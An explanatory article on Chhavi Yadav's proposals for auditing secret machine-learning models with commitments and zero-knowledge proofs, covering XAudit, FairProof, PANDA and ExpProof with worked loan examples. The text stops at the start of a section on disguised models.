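# Chhavi Yadav's case for cryptographically verifiable auditing of confidential AI models

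## Why Yadav argues that ordinary audits fail for secret models

Cryptographically verifiable auditing is a proposed way to check machine learning models that their owners keep secret. The owner proves a fact about the model, for example that it treats similar people alike, and outsiders check the proof without seeing the model. The usual example is a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The bank refuses an applicant, who wonders whether sex or race affected the decision. The bank says the model is fair but will not show it to anyone.

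Yadav, a machine learning researcher, finished a PhD at UC San Diego under Kamalika Chaudhuri in May 2025 and is now a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon University. With Chaudhuri, the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh and others, Yadav has argued that the bank could back up its claim with two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A model that a bank might use consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an applicant's data. A commitment is a string that the bank computes from the weights and publishes. In *FairProof*, Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) give the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that the string reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the bank cannot find different weights that produce the same string. One simple way to make a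 commitment is to run the weights and a long random number through a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can practically reverse such a function or find two inputs that give the same output.

The applicant can't tell from the published commitment alone whether the committed model produced the refusal. To prove that it did without revealing the weights, the bank needs a zero-knowledge proof. The bank is the prover, and the applicant, an auditor or a regulator is the verifier. Both know a public procedure *P* that outputs 1 when some statement holds. The prover also has a secret *w*, here the weights, and must convince the verifier that *P*(*x*, *w*) = 1, where *x* is everything both sides can see. In the loan case, *P* might check that *w* matches the published commitment and that a model with weights *w*, given this applicant's data, outputs a refusal.

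Such a proof must meet three conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement can always convince an honest verifier. Soundness means that a cheating prover with a false statement fails, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that even a cheating verifier learns nothing about *w* beyond the truth of the statement.

A proof can convince someone that a claim is true without teaching them anything else, as a textbook game shows. A woman has a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that the colours differ. The friend hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She can answer correctly every time because she sees the difference. If the colours were the same, she would have to guess, and the chance of twenty correct guesses in a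 row would be below one in a million. The friend ends up convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red. Modern systems replace the back-and-forth with a single short file that anyone can check.

Cryptographers showed decades ago that such proofs exist for any statement that a computer can check quickly once it has the secret. But Yadav and colleagues point out in *FairProof* that proving even moderately complex statements can take a great deal of computation.

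### The argument and its weakest premise

The most compact version of the case is a two-page research statement, Yadav (2025), in *The Mainstays of Trustworthy Machine Learning*. (Its other strands are a demonstration that people can manipulate influence scores, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, and work on testing whether "unlearning" really removes facts from a language model.) Yadav does not number the steps of the argument, but there are four:

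1. People affected by a model need some assurance about it.
2. Owners keep their models secret, for legal and commercial reasons.
3. Third-party audits, in which an outside auditor sends queries to the model and studies the answers, do not give that assurance.
4. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can.

To show the need for assurance, Yadav cites the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and President Biden's executive order on AI as rules that demand explainability, privacy and fairness. President Trump revoked the order, number 14110, on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The need largely remains, since an applicant who suspects discrimination wants an answer whether or not a regulator requires one. The applicant also has less reason than usual to trust the bank's own explanation. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues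 (2025) note in *ExpProof* that an honest explanation of a refusal could help the applicant prove discrimination in court, so the bank has a reason to offer one that nobody can contest.

Yadav's statement mostly takes secrecy as given, mentioning legal and intellectual-property reasons only briefly. A critic could reply that the law should require owners to open the model, or that auditors should have inside access. Owners have resisted this. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report that Google, when lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better checks than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

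That kind of testing is what Yadav considers inadequate, for three reasons.

One problem Yadav sees with ordinary audits is that they leak the model. Each query gives the auditor an input and the model's answer to it. With enough of these pairs, the auditor can train a working copy of the model, a process researchers call distillation.

Query audits also let the bank swap models, because nothing ties the model it uses to answer the auditor to the one it uses for customers. The bank could change models after the audit, or use different models for different applicants. Other researchers share this worry. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, a 2025 paper, lists studies in which platforms could manipulate fairness audits through published data, explanations or answers to queries. It proposes using what the auditor already knows to counter manipulation, without cryptography.

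The last fault is that an audit's result depends on the reference data, the set of cases on which the auditor tests the model. Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential-PROFITT*, warn that fairness audits can be highly sensitive to the choice of this data. As part of the reason, Casper and colleagues explain that auditors cannot test every possible input, so they rely on rules of thumb about which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

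Yadav also cites *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019), which describes a way for an unfair lender to look fair. The lender publishes a sample of its past decisions, chosen so that both groups appear to be approved at similar rates while the sample as a whole stays as close as possible to the full data. In experiments on criminal-justice and census data, even a detector with its own independent sample of the population could not reliably spot the fraud. The paper supports Yadav's point only in part, because the method depends on the owner selecting and publishing the data and so does not work against an auditor who writes the queries.

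Casper and colleagues, whom Yadav cites, share Yadav's criticisms of query-only audits but propose a different solution. They recommend giving auditors access to weights, code and documentation, with technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks.

Some working auditors reject the diagnosis. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms, responds directly to Casper and colleagues in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Her audits examine how a system treated actual people, using all the historical data she can get from willing companies or through regulators who insist on it, rather than invented test inputs. She thinks an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and that finding the cause is a job for the people who fix it.

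This seems like a good answer to the worry about reference data. It also partly answers the worry about swapping, because a full record of real decisions shows how people fared under whatever models the bank used. But it needs a complete and truthful record, which the lender imagined by Fukuchi and colleagues would not supply. It also covers only past decisions, and a finding about thousands of applicants may not tell one person much about one refusal. The case against ordinary audits is weaker than Yadav's statement suggests when a regulator can compel full records and the question is about groups. It is much stronger for an individual customer, who cannot compel those records.

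In a query audit, an outsider estimates a property of the model, whereas in Yadav's framework the owner states the property's value and proves that it was computed correctly. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a cryptographic commitment to the model guards against the owner swapping it for another. Most earlier work in this area proved that a given output came from a given model, and Yadav presents proving properties of the model itself as the main advance. In the conference slides for *FairProof*, Yadav, Roy-Chowdhury and colleagues are more guarded, writing only that zero-knowledge proofs "might be a promising solution" for auditing.

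### What *XAudit* found when the owner is honest

Yadav's criticism of query audits applies to some of Yadav's own work. One of the 2025 statement's two examples of third-party auditing is *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), which aimed to make such audits more efficient. *XAudit* assumes conditions that favor the auditor, including an owner who tells the truth, so it is a useful test of the claim that query audits fail.

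In the protocol, the auditor picks an input and sends it to the model's owner, who returns the model's output and an explanation of a type agreed on beforehand. The auditor then either sends another query or stops and answers Yes or No on whether the model has a given property. A score *s*(*h*) between 0 and 1 measures how far a model *h* has the property. A successful auditor must say No whenever the score is 0, and must say Yes with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the score is above a threshold ε. For scores in between, either answer is acceptable.

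An auditor can check only some properties by querying a model. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that agree on every input also have the same score. In symbols, if *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*) for every *x*, then *s*(*h*₁) = *s*(*h*₂). When this condition fails, an auditor could send every possible query and still not know the answer. Suppose a former customer wants to know whether the bank trained its model on their records. Two models might behave identically even though the bank used the records for only one of them. *XAudit* leaves aside questions about data deletion because they concern how the owner trained the model.

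The paper studies one property, feature sensitivity, which is whether changing only one feature of an input can change the output. The score is the share of input pairs differing only in that feature that get different outputs. An auditor with no explanations can test pairs at random, and needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching a model that responds to the feature in 1% of pairs.

If the model is linear, a counterfactual explanation reduces this to a single query. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and approves when the total is positive. The counterfactual is the nearest input that gets the opposite decision. Suppose the bank uses income, a number representing the applicant's neighbourhood, and existing debt, with weights (2, 0, −1) and no bias. The auditor submits (1, 5, 0), the total is 2, and the bank approves.

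The boundary between approval and refusal is where the total equals zero. The shortest route to it runs at right angles to the boundary, which is also the direction of the weights. To get there, divide the total, 2, by the squared length of the weights, 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, and subtract that multiple of the weights from the input:

(1, 5, 0) − 0.4 × (2, 0, −1) = (0.2, 5, 0.4)

At this point the total is 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, as required on the boundary. The counterfactual lies slightly further along the same line. The difference between the input and the boundary point is (0.8, 0, −0.4), which is 0.4 times the weights, and the zero in the middle shows that the model does not use the neighbourhood. Yadav and colleagues prove that this works without error for every linear model.

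The auditor now also knows that income counts twice as much as debt and in the opposite direction. *XAudit* calls this partial learning, because the auditor recovers the weights only up to scale and does not need the bias. But in a linear model the scale does not affect any decision, and a point on the boundary plus the direction perpendicular to it are enough to determine the whole boundary. The most efficient audit possible therefore reveals enough for the auditor to reproduce essentially every decision the bank will make with this model.

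It is less clear how far this conflict extends to other models. Random testing is slow, but it works without reconstructing any part of the model. Yadav and colleagues also prove that anyone who can learn a model exactly in *T* queries can audit it in *T* queries, and they stress that an auditor can sometimes stop much earlier, knowing only part of the model. Efficiency and secrecy are therefore in tension, but *XAudit* does not show that every audit must reveal the whole model.

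The paper's experiments with decision trees show the same tension. A decision tree sorts each applicant through a series of questions, and the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. The auditor checks whether the suspect feature appears on that path. If it doesn't, the auditor changes the input so that it follows a different branch, then queries the tree again. On a credit default dataset, with sex as the suspect feature and a tree 15 levels deep, this method took an average of 54 queries over 1,000 runs, against 905 for random testing. Of the tree's 1,030 nodes, 20 used sex. The difference was smaller for shallower trees on the same data (17 queries against 176 at depth 9), and on a forest cover dataset random testing never needed more than 17 queries.

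Every tree in these experiments used the suspect feature, so the averages measure how long it takes to find a feature that is present. A fair bank would want the auditor to confirm that its model ignores sex. To be sure of that from the paths alone, the auditor may have to follow every path, which would reveal the whole tree.

### Two admissions that led to the later work

All these results assume that the owner answers truthfully. In the discussion at the end of *XAudit*, Yadav and colleagues concede that if the owner takes every output and explanation from an entirely different model, "there is no way for an auditor to detect it". They suggest that the owner might hand the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead. Both sides would have to trust that party, and someone would still have to make sure that the owner handed over the model it actually uses.

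An owner who gives true outputs and false explanations is easier to catch, but the checks can require heavy computation or many queries. To check a counterfactual, the auditor can search for a point with the opposite output that is closer to the original input than the counterfactual is, but this search is computationally hard for some kinds of model. Anchors are explanations that mark out a region where the output should stay the same. Checking them takes so many queries that Yadav and colleagues advise an auditor who expects lies to ignore the explanations and test at random. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) later proved more broadly that even users who pool all their queries and explanations may need an impractically large number of them to check a provider's explanations for consistency, especially when the data have many features.

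Yadav and colleagues also admit that an efficient auditor has to extract at least part of the model that the owner is hiding. They write that zero-knowledge proofs can resolve this privacy problem, but leave adapting their framework to cryptographic tools for future work.

The later papers don't rely on an auditor who queries the model. If the bank commits to its weights before it serves anyone, and proves that each result came from those weights, it can't switch to another model unnoticed. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing else about the weights. *FairProof* applies this method to a measure of how fairly the model treats people similar to a given customer, and *ExpProof* applies it to the explanation that comes with a decision.

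## FairProof: proving that a secret model treats similar people alike

With FairProof, the bank sends each applicant a decision, a number and a proof. The number, which the researchers call a fairness certificate, measures how far the applicant's details could change before the decision might change, whatever the applicant's sex or race. The proof shows that the bank computed the number correctly from the weights it committed to.

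### The measure

The certificate rests on a definition called local individual fairness. Let *f* be the model, *x*\* the applicant's data and *d* a measure of how different two people are. The model is ε-individually fair at *x*\* if

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*\*) for every *x* with *d*(*x*, *x*\*) ≤ ε

and the applicant's certificate is meant to be the largest ε for which this holds. Someone has to choose *d*. Yadav and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance over all the features except the sensitive ones, which they leave out. Two people who differ only in sex are therefore at distance zero, and the model has to treat them alike however small ε is. In the experiments the features are standardised, so a radius of 0.5 means half a standard deviation in one feature, or smaller changes in several at once.

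A local measure gives each customer a certificate about their own case, and the bank can compute it from a finished model, however it trained the model. In the ICML conference version, Yadav and colleagues add that they do not consider this a perfect measure of fairness and doubt that one exists.

FairProof computes the certificate by turning the fairness question into one about robustness, which is how far an input can move before a classifier changes its answer. Researchers study this mostly because attackers can fool classifiers with tiny alterations. FairProof fixes the sensitive feature at one of its possible values and finds the distance from the applicant's other features to the decision boundary, where approval turns into refusal. It repeats this for every value and takes the smallest distance. With several sensitive features, it has to cover every combination, so two sexes and five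 racial categories would need ten searches.

Suppose the bank approves anyone for whom *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5*s* is at least 1, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two financial scores and *s* is 0 for men and 1 for women. An applicant has scores (1, 1). The boundary for men is the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, which is (2 − 1)/√2 = 0.707 from the applicant. The boundary for women is the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1.5, which is 0.5/√2 = 0.354 away. The certificate is the smaller distance, 0.354, and the bank will approve any man or woman whose scores are closer than that to the applicant's.

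A small certificate is harder to interpret. It is not evidence of discrimination, because a borderline applicant would get one even from a bank that ignored sex entirely. If such a bank approved everyone with *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1, an applicant with scores (0.51, 0.5) would get a certificate of only 0.007.

### A case the published algorithm leaves open

Under the original rule, the bank approves a man with scores (0.7, 0.6), because 1.3 is above 1, and refuses a woman with the same scores, because 1.3 − 0.5 is below 1. Changing *s* alone flips the decision, so by the definition no positive radius is valid. But the two distances are 0.3/√2 = 0.212 for men and 0.2/√2 = 0.141 for women, so the procedure would give a certificate of 0.141 to someone facing the discrimination that the certificate should rule out.

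Yadav and colleagues present the procedure as equivalent to the definition, but the two are equivalent only when the applicant would get the same decision under every value of the sensitive feature. Each search measures how far one can move from its starting point before the decision changes. Here one search starts from an approved man and the other from a refused woman, and the procedure never compares those two decisions.

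None of the eleven algorithms in the paper makes that comparison. The proof of inference, which shows that the decision came from the committed model, covers only the applicant's actual data. The paper's formal definition of security requires that a bank almost never pass verification if someone within the stated radius would get a different decision, but the supporting lemmas cover separate steps of the search, and none addresses this case. An implementation could close the gap by proving the decision for each value of the sensitive feature and reporting zero if any two differ. With one two-valued feature, that would take only one extra proof of inference.

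### Finding the boundary in a neural network

In the loan example, the boundary is a single straight line. FairProof deals with neural networks built from ReLU units, and these networks have boundaries with many flat pieces. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). For example, a unit that computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5 is on for the applicant at (1, 1) and off for the one at (0.7, 0.6).

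As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like one linear formula. The units therefore divide the space of possible applicants into flat-sided regions called polytopes, each with its own on-off pattern and linear formula. The flat sides are called facets. Crossing a facet into the next region normally switches just one unit. Some facets also lie on the decision boundary, where the scores for approval and refusal are equal.

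A network with six hidden units has up to 2⁶ = 64 on-off patterns, and each extra unit can double the number, so measuring the distance to every piece of the boundary soon becomes impossible. FairProof instead adapts GeoCert, a search algorithm from Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis's *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019). GeoCert starts in the applicant's own region, measures the distance to each of its facets and adds them to a queue. It then takes the nearest facet from the queue. If that facet is on the decision boundary, the search ends. If not, GeoCert adds the facets of the region on the other side to the queue and again takes the nearest. The search spreads outwards from the applicant and usually visits only a small part of the space, although Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that its worst-case performance is poor.

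FairProof handles the sensitive feature by substituting a fixed value for it in the inequalities that describe each region. In the loan example, setting *s* = 1 turns *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5*s* ≥ 1 into *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1.5. The search then runs over the remaining features.

GeoCert finds the exact distance to a facet by solving a small optimisation problem, which would take a lot of computation to verify inside a zero-knowledge proof. Yadav and colleagues instead use the distance to the hyperplane, the infinite flat surface that contains the facet. This takes only simple arithmetic: |*b* − *a*·*x*\*| / ‖*a*‖ for a hyperplane *a*·*x* = *b*. The result can be shorter than the true distance but never longer. If the applicant is at (0, 0) and the facet is the segment from (1, 2) to (1, 3), the true distance is √5, or about 2.24, but the distance to the line through the segment is 1.

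FairProof proves that the search still returns a number no larger than GeoCert's exact answer. A straight line from the applicant to the nearest point of the decision boundary crosses only facets whose hyperplanes are no further away than that point. Until the search ends, at least one of those facets is in the queue, so the search can't stop at a larger number. The drawback is that some applicants get a smaller certificate than GeoCert would give them.

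### What the bank has to prove

Before it serves any customers, the bank commits to its weights. It also computes one representative point inside every region and one on every facet to make later checks easier. The number of regions and facets grows exponentially with the number of hidden units, but the bank does this work only once and can spread it over many machines.

When an applicant arrives, the bank runs the search and proves that it followed the rules. Proving that it had built every region correctly would be far too slow, so the proof covers only the regions that the search visited. It has five parts:

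1. **The starting region.** The bank runs the applicant's data through the committed weights, obtains the on-off pattern and derives the matching region.
2. **The distances.** The bank proves the arithmetic in the hyperplane formula for each facet it measured.
3. **Each move to a neighbour.** Using the new region's representative point, the bank shows that the region belongs to the committed model, that its on-off pattern differs from the previous one in exactly one unit, and that the two regions share the facet in question.
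4. **The boundary.** At the facet's representative point, the bank compares the model's scores for approval and refusal. They must be equal where the search stops. At each earlier facet, the bank proves that it had not yet reached the boundary.
5. **The order.** Standard proof tools have no built-in queue, so the bank proves that each facet it took was the nearest of those waiting.

The bank then proves that the certificate is the smallest of the results for the different sensitive values and adds the proof of inference for the decision. It can prepare parts of the neighbour and boundary proofs in advance.

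The applicant still knows the model's architecture, meaning the type of network and the sizes of its layers, because it is public. The proof also reveals how many facets the search went through for each value of the sensitive feature. Yadav and colleagues show that, beyond this, the proof reveals only the decision and the certificate.

The certificates themselves can reveal a good deal about the model, though. In the loan example, applicants with scores (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) would get certificates of 0.354, 1.061 and 1.061. Raising either score by 1 adds 0.707, so both scores count equally, and the first certificate places the women's boundary at *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1.5. The three applicants could work this out together if they knew that the rule was linear, much as an auditor can with *XAudit*'s counterfactuals. Each certificate would reveal far less about a neural network, because it describes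 only a small part of the boundary. In the ICML version, Yadav and colleagues warn that people might game the system in ways that expose the weights.

### Results on very small networks

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on three standard datasets: Adult (income), Default Credit (loan defaults) and German Credit (loan applications). The sensitive feature was gender in the first two and foreign-worker status in the third. Each network had two hidden layers, with at most eight units in the first and four in the second. For each network, they averaged resource use over 100 randomly chosen test cases, on an Intel i9 processor without parallel computing.

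| Dataset | Units in the two hidden layers | Proving time per customer, minutes | Facets traversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2, 4 | 1.17 | 13 |
| German Credit | 4, 2 | 4.90 | 40 |
| Default Credit | 2, 4 | 2.08 | 25 |
| Default Credit | 4, 2 | 3.52 | 28 |
| Adult | 4, 2 | 3.94 | 41 |
| Adult | 8, 2 | 3.94 | 38 |

The paper's introduction highlights the first row, the fastest of the six, with 1.17 minutes and a 43.5 KB proof. The researchers have elsewhere given a maximum of about 4 minutes, but the average for the larger German Credit network is above that. These times exclude the work done in advance, which would add another 3.61 minutes for that network. Checking a proof takes the customer about 3 seconds at most, and the largest proofs are about 200 KB.

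The researchers also tested whether certificates distinguish fair models from unfair ones. They trained the "fair" models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the "unfair" ones without it, because earlier work had linked overfitting to unfairness. The fair models got larger certificates. This is only limited evidence that certificates track fairness, because weight decay tends to make a model less responsive to every feature, which would lengthen the distance to the boundary even if the sensitive feature played no part. A more direct test would compare models that differ only in how much they rely on gender.

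Yadav and colleagues write that the number of facets can be huge in larger networks and that running FairProof on them "may not be practically feasible anymore". They suggest verifying only the final layers and leave this to future work. But the final layers receive the output of the earlier ones, which may already have combined gender with the other inputs. A certificate for the final layers would describe distances between the network's internal values, and it is unclear what an applicant could learn from that.

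### PANDA and the cost objection

A system called PANDA, which appeared in August 2026, makes it much harder to argue that fairness proofs will never work for models of a useful size. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) used it to prove robustness claims about image classifiers with 2.9 million parameters. By their account, FairProof can handle networks of around 100 parameters. Proving one claim with PANDA took about three to six minutes on average, depending on the network, and checking it took 9 to 14 seconds.

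Zhong and colleagues also ran PANDA and FairProof on the same machines. On FairProof's Adult network, PANDA took 34.9 seconds to make a proof and FairProof took 66.0, including 9.2 for work done in advance. PANDA's proof was much larger (4 MB against 19.1 KB) and took longer to check (1.21 seconds against 0.02). This comparison rests on a single test, and Zhong and colleagues had to rewrite the code for FairProof's advance work because the FairProof team never released it. The systems differ much more clearly in the size of network they can handle. On the smallest image network, with 20 units per hidden layer, FairProof's advance work took 32 minutes. Of five attempts to produce a proof, four ran past an hour and the other ran out of memory at 512 GB.

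FairProof was the only earlier system that Zhong and colleagues considered directly comparable. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also lets an owner prove that a secret model is fair, but Zhong and colleagues classify the property it proves as global fairness, which concerns aggregate statistics rather than the decision on one applicant.

PANDA scales better because it never goes from region to region. It uses an existing method, CROWN, to check whether any input within a proposed radius could change the decision. CROWN works out the range of inputs each unit could receive, then bounds the unit's output between two straight lines. Suppose a ReLU unit's input *z* lies between −1 and 3. The output is 0 at one end and 3 at the other, so the line 0.75(*z* + 1) passes through both ends and is never below the true output, while the line *z* is never above it. CROWN combines such lines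 across the layers to get a linear limit on how far any rival class could outscore the predicted one. If that limit is zero or less, the decision can't change.

For a network with *m* layers of *n* units, this takes on the order of *m*²*n*³ steps. For each layer, CROWN passes back through all the earlier layers, and each step of a pass multiplies two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. Doubling the network's width multiplies the work by about eight, whereas in FairProof a single extra unit can double the number of regions.

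PANDA also saves effort by choosing the lines outside the proof, so the owner only has to prove that they are valid. For a ReLU unit, this means checking the upper line at the two ends of the range and confirming that the lower line has an allowed slope and passes through zero. For smoother units, such as sigmoids, checks at four points are enough.

PANDA's experiments concern robustness, but an owner could use the same method to prove local individual fairness, with one claim for each value of the sensitive feature. This would also deal with the applicant at (0.7, 0.6), provided every claim named the same decision. Each claim states the predicted class openly, so the bank could not prove "approved" for the region around a woman its model refuses.

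CROWN is fast but imprecise. At an input of 0, the ReLU unit in the example outputs 0, but the upper line allows 0.75. This slack builds up over many units, so CROWN can fail to confirm a true claim. Zhong and colleagues tried PANDA only on claims that CROWN had already confirmed. These were nearly all the claims for the image networks, but only 3 out of 100 for a network that distinguishes human text from machine text. Some of the other 97 claims may have been false, but CROWN cannot show which. A bank using this method might be unable to give a certificate to an applicant it treated fairly.

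PANDA also rounds the model's numbers to integers, as most such proof systems do. Zhong and colleagues have not proved that rounding can never cause a false claim to be accepted. They measured how far it shifts CROWN's limits and describe the shift as single-digit percentages, but they report 12.6% for FairProof's Adult network, where they used coarser rounding.

The code the researchers timed lacks the protocols' zero-knowledge layer, and they warn against using it to protect a confidential model. They expect adding the layer to lengthen proving times by only a small constant factor. Even if that factor were three, each proof for the largest networks would take less than twenty minutes, which is slow for a loan website but feasible when a customer disputes a refusal.

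## ExpProof: proving that an explanation was computed as promised

ExpProof lets the bank give a refused applicant an explanation and prove that it computed the explanation by a published method, using the same secret model that made the decision. FairProof's certificate does not include a reason for the refusal.

The applicant needs a proof because the bank gains most from an explanation that nobody can contest. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with debugging, where developers want the most informative explanation.

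The bank also has many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation methods on the same model and person, and the results differed on which features mattered most. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. They argue that no one of these is the correct explanation, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision.

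Yadav and colleagues point out that secrecy also gives the bank cruder options, such as explaining the decision using a different, more innocent-looking model or not running the advertised method at all. Customers could look for inconsistencies between explanations and decisions, but this puts the burden of proof on them, and each customer has only one decision and one explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* shows that pooling these doesn't help much, because each explanation covers a region around one person that often contains hardly anyone else.

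### How LIME explains a decision

ExpProof uses LIME, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME works with any kind of model because it needs only the model's answers. To explain one decision, the bank would:

1. make up a few hundred applicants whose data differ slightly from the real applicant's, and run the model on each;
2. weight each made-up applicant by exp(−distance²/σ²), so that closer ones count for more (σ sets how quickly the weight falls);
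3. fit a linear formula that predicts the model's answers from the features, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero;
4. report the features with the largest coefficients.

If income gets a coefficient of 0.8 and debt −0.5, then for people close to this applicant, more income helps and more debt hurts. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly non-linear even this close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

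### What the bank proves

ExpProof aims to guarantee that the bank uses the same model for every customer, uses that model for both a decision and its explanation, and runs the explanation method correctly. It also aims to ensure that the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the decision and explanation already reveal, and that honest proofs pass while false ones almost never do. Yadav and colleagues assume that the bank trained its model honestly and that LIME's settings are public and honestly chosen.

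As in FairProof, the bank first commits to its weights. The rest of the work is in proving each step of LIME.

A dishonest bank that controlled the random samples could draw a thousand sets and keep the one whose explanation gives sex the least importance. In ExpProof, both sides contribute to the randomness. The bank commits to a secret random number in advance, and the applicant sends another with the request. The sum of the two numbers is the key for a hash function, Poseidon, whose outputs determine the samples. Neither side can steer the result, because the bank fixes its number before seeing the applicant's, and the applicant never sees the bank's.

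Proof systems work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so the exponential in LIME's weights is hard to handle. ExpProof uses a public table of the exponential's inputs and outputs, and the bank proves that each value it used appears there. A second table converts evenly spread samples into normally distributed ones. The bank also adds a proof of inference for every sample.

### Checking the fit without redoing it

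Fitting the linear formula means searching for the coefficients that minimise an error plus a penalty. Repeating the search inside a proof would be slow, but the bank only has to prove that its answer is good enough. Suppose there is one coefficient, *w*, and the bank must minimise

0.5(*w* − 3)² + |*w*|

The first term pulls *w* towards 3, where it fits the data best, and the penalty pulls it towards 0. The minimum is at *w* = 2, where the value is 2.5.

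The bank can convince someone that no other *w* does better by supplying a lower bound. For any number *u* between −1 and 1, |*w*| is at least *uw*, so the whole expression is at least 0.5(*w* − 3)² + *uw*. The smallest value of this second expression is 3*u* − 0.5*u*². With *u* = 1 that is 2.5, so no *w* can bring the original expression below 2.5. Such a bound is called a dual value, and the distance between it and the value the bank achieved is the duality gap.

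The gap also bounds the error from rounding. If the bank reports *w* = 2.1, the value is 0.405 + 2.1 = 2.505, which is provably within 0.005 of the best possible.

With *n* samples in a table *X* and the model's answers in a list *y*, the bank minimises

*l*(*w*) = ‖*Xw* − *y*‖²/(2*n*) + α‖*w*‖₁

where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and α sets the strength of the penalty. Any list *v* for which every entry of *X*ᵀ*v* lies between −α and α gives a lower bound, *g*(*v*) = −*n*‖*v*‖²/2 − *v*ᵀ*y*. The bank keeps *w* and *v* secret and proves that *v* meets this condition and that *l*(*w*) − *g*(*v*) is no more than a public threshold, 0.001 in the experiments.

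A small gap can accompany a larger error in the coefficients. In the example, the gap was 0.005 and the error was 0.1. The possible error grows when the samples lie close together, as they do in ExpProof. With normally distributed samples that vary by 0.2 standard deviations in each feature, a gap of 0.001 allows an error of about √(2 × 0.001/0.2²) = 0.22. Within that margin, a bank could choose an explanation that ranks sex below another feature with a similar coefficient. Yadav and colleagues give a general bound of this kind and recommend that the customer or a regulator set the threshold. Lowering it to 0.00001 would reduce the possible error to about 0.02, but the bank might have to calculate with more decimal places.

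### What an explanation costs

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on the same three datasets as FairProof. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests, which combine the votes of several decision trees, had five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 samples and listed five features. The results are averages over 50 inputs. On a server with 64 processors, a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to make and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most about 13 KB. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

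To measure how faithful an explanation was, the researchers counted how often its linear formula agreed with the model on 1,000 nearby points. Leaving out LIME's distance weights made no clear difference to faithfulness and reduced the computation needed for the proofs. The weights probably mattered little because, at the settings used, a typical sample gets a weight of about 0.93, so nearly all samples count about the same.

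For larger models, the proofs of inference dominate the cost. In a separate test with 16 units per layer, they took 42 seconds for 2 layers and 319 seconds for 40, while the proofs for the sampling and the fit stayed at roughly 25 and 60 seconds. (For 2 layers these parts add up to about two minutes, more than the total reported above, presumably because the researchers timed them separately and each has fixed costs.)

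ExpProof can directly use any improvement in proofs of inference, and these proofs have become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), lists 803 seconds for the 2024 system zkLLM to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, the 300 passes for one explanation would take about 67 hours. The review also lists a commercial system, Attestable, that proves 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a newer chip, which would cut the 300 passes to a little over three hours.

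### BorderLIME

Ordinary LIME reveals little about the model's decision when an applicant is far from the decision boundary. If the model refuses all 300 made-up applicants, the best formula is a constant, which gives no reason for the refusal. The constant would still get a perfect score for faithfulness, because it agrees with the model on every made-up applicant.

BorderLIME first finds a point where the decision changes and then runs LIME there. It searches outwards from the applicant in a few random directions, up to five in the experiments, and uses the closest point it finds with the opposite decision. The bank also has to prove that it ran this search correctly.

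| Model | Method | Proving time, minutes | Checking time, seconds | Proof size, KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 | 0.11 | 10.4 |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 | 0.30 | 18.3 |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 | 0.14 | 16.2 |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 | 0.44 | 17.3 |

Proving takes roughly four times as long, but the applicant gets an explanation based on both approvals and refusals. In the tests, these explanations were at least as faithful as ordinary LIME's, and sometimes more so. But they describe the model's behaviour around a point on the decision boundary rather than around the applicant. With 23 features, as in the Default Credit data, and a flat boundary, the closest boundary point found by searching in five random directions is typically about four times as far from the applicant as the nearest one. The person at that point may have little in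 common with the applicant.

### A correct explanation of a disguised model

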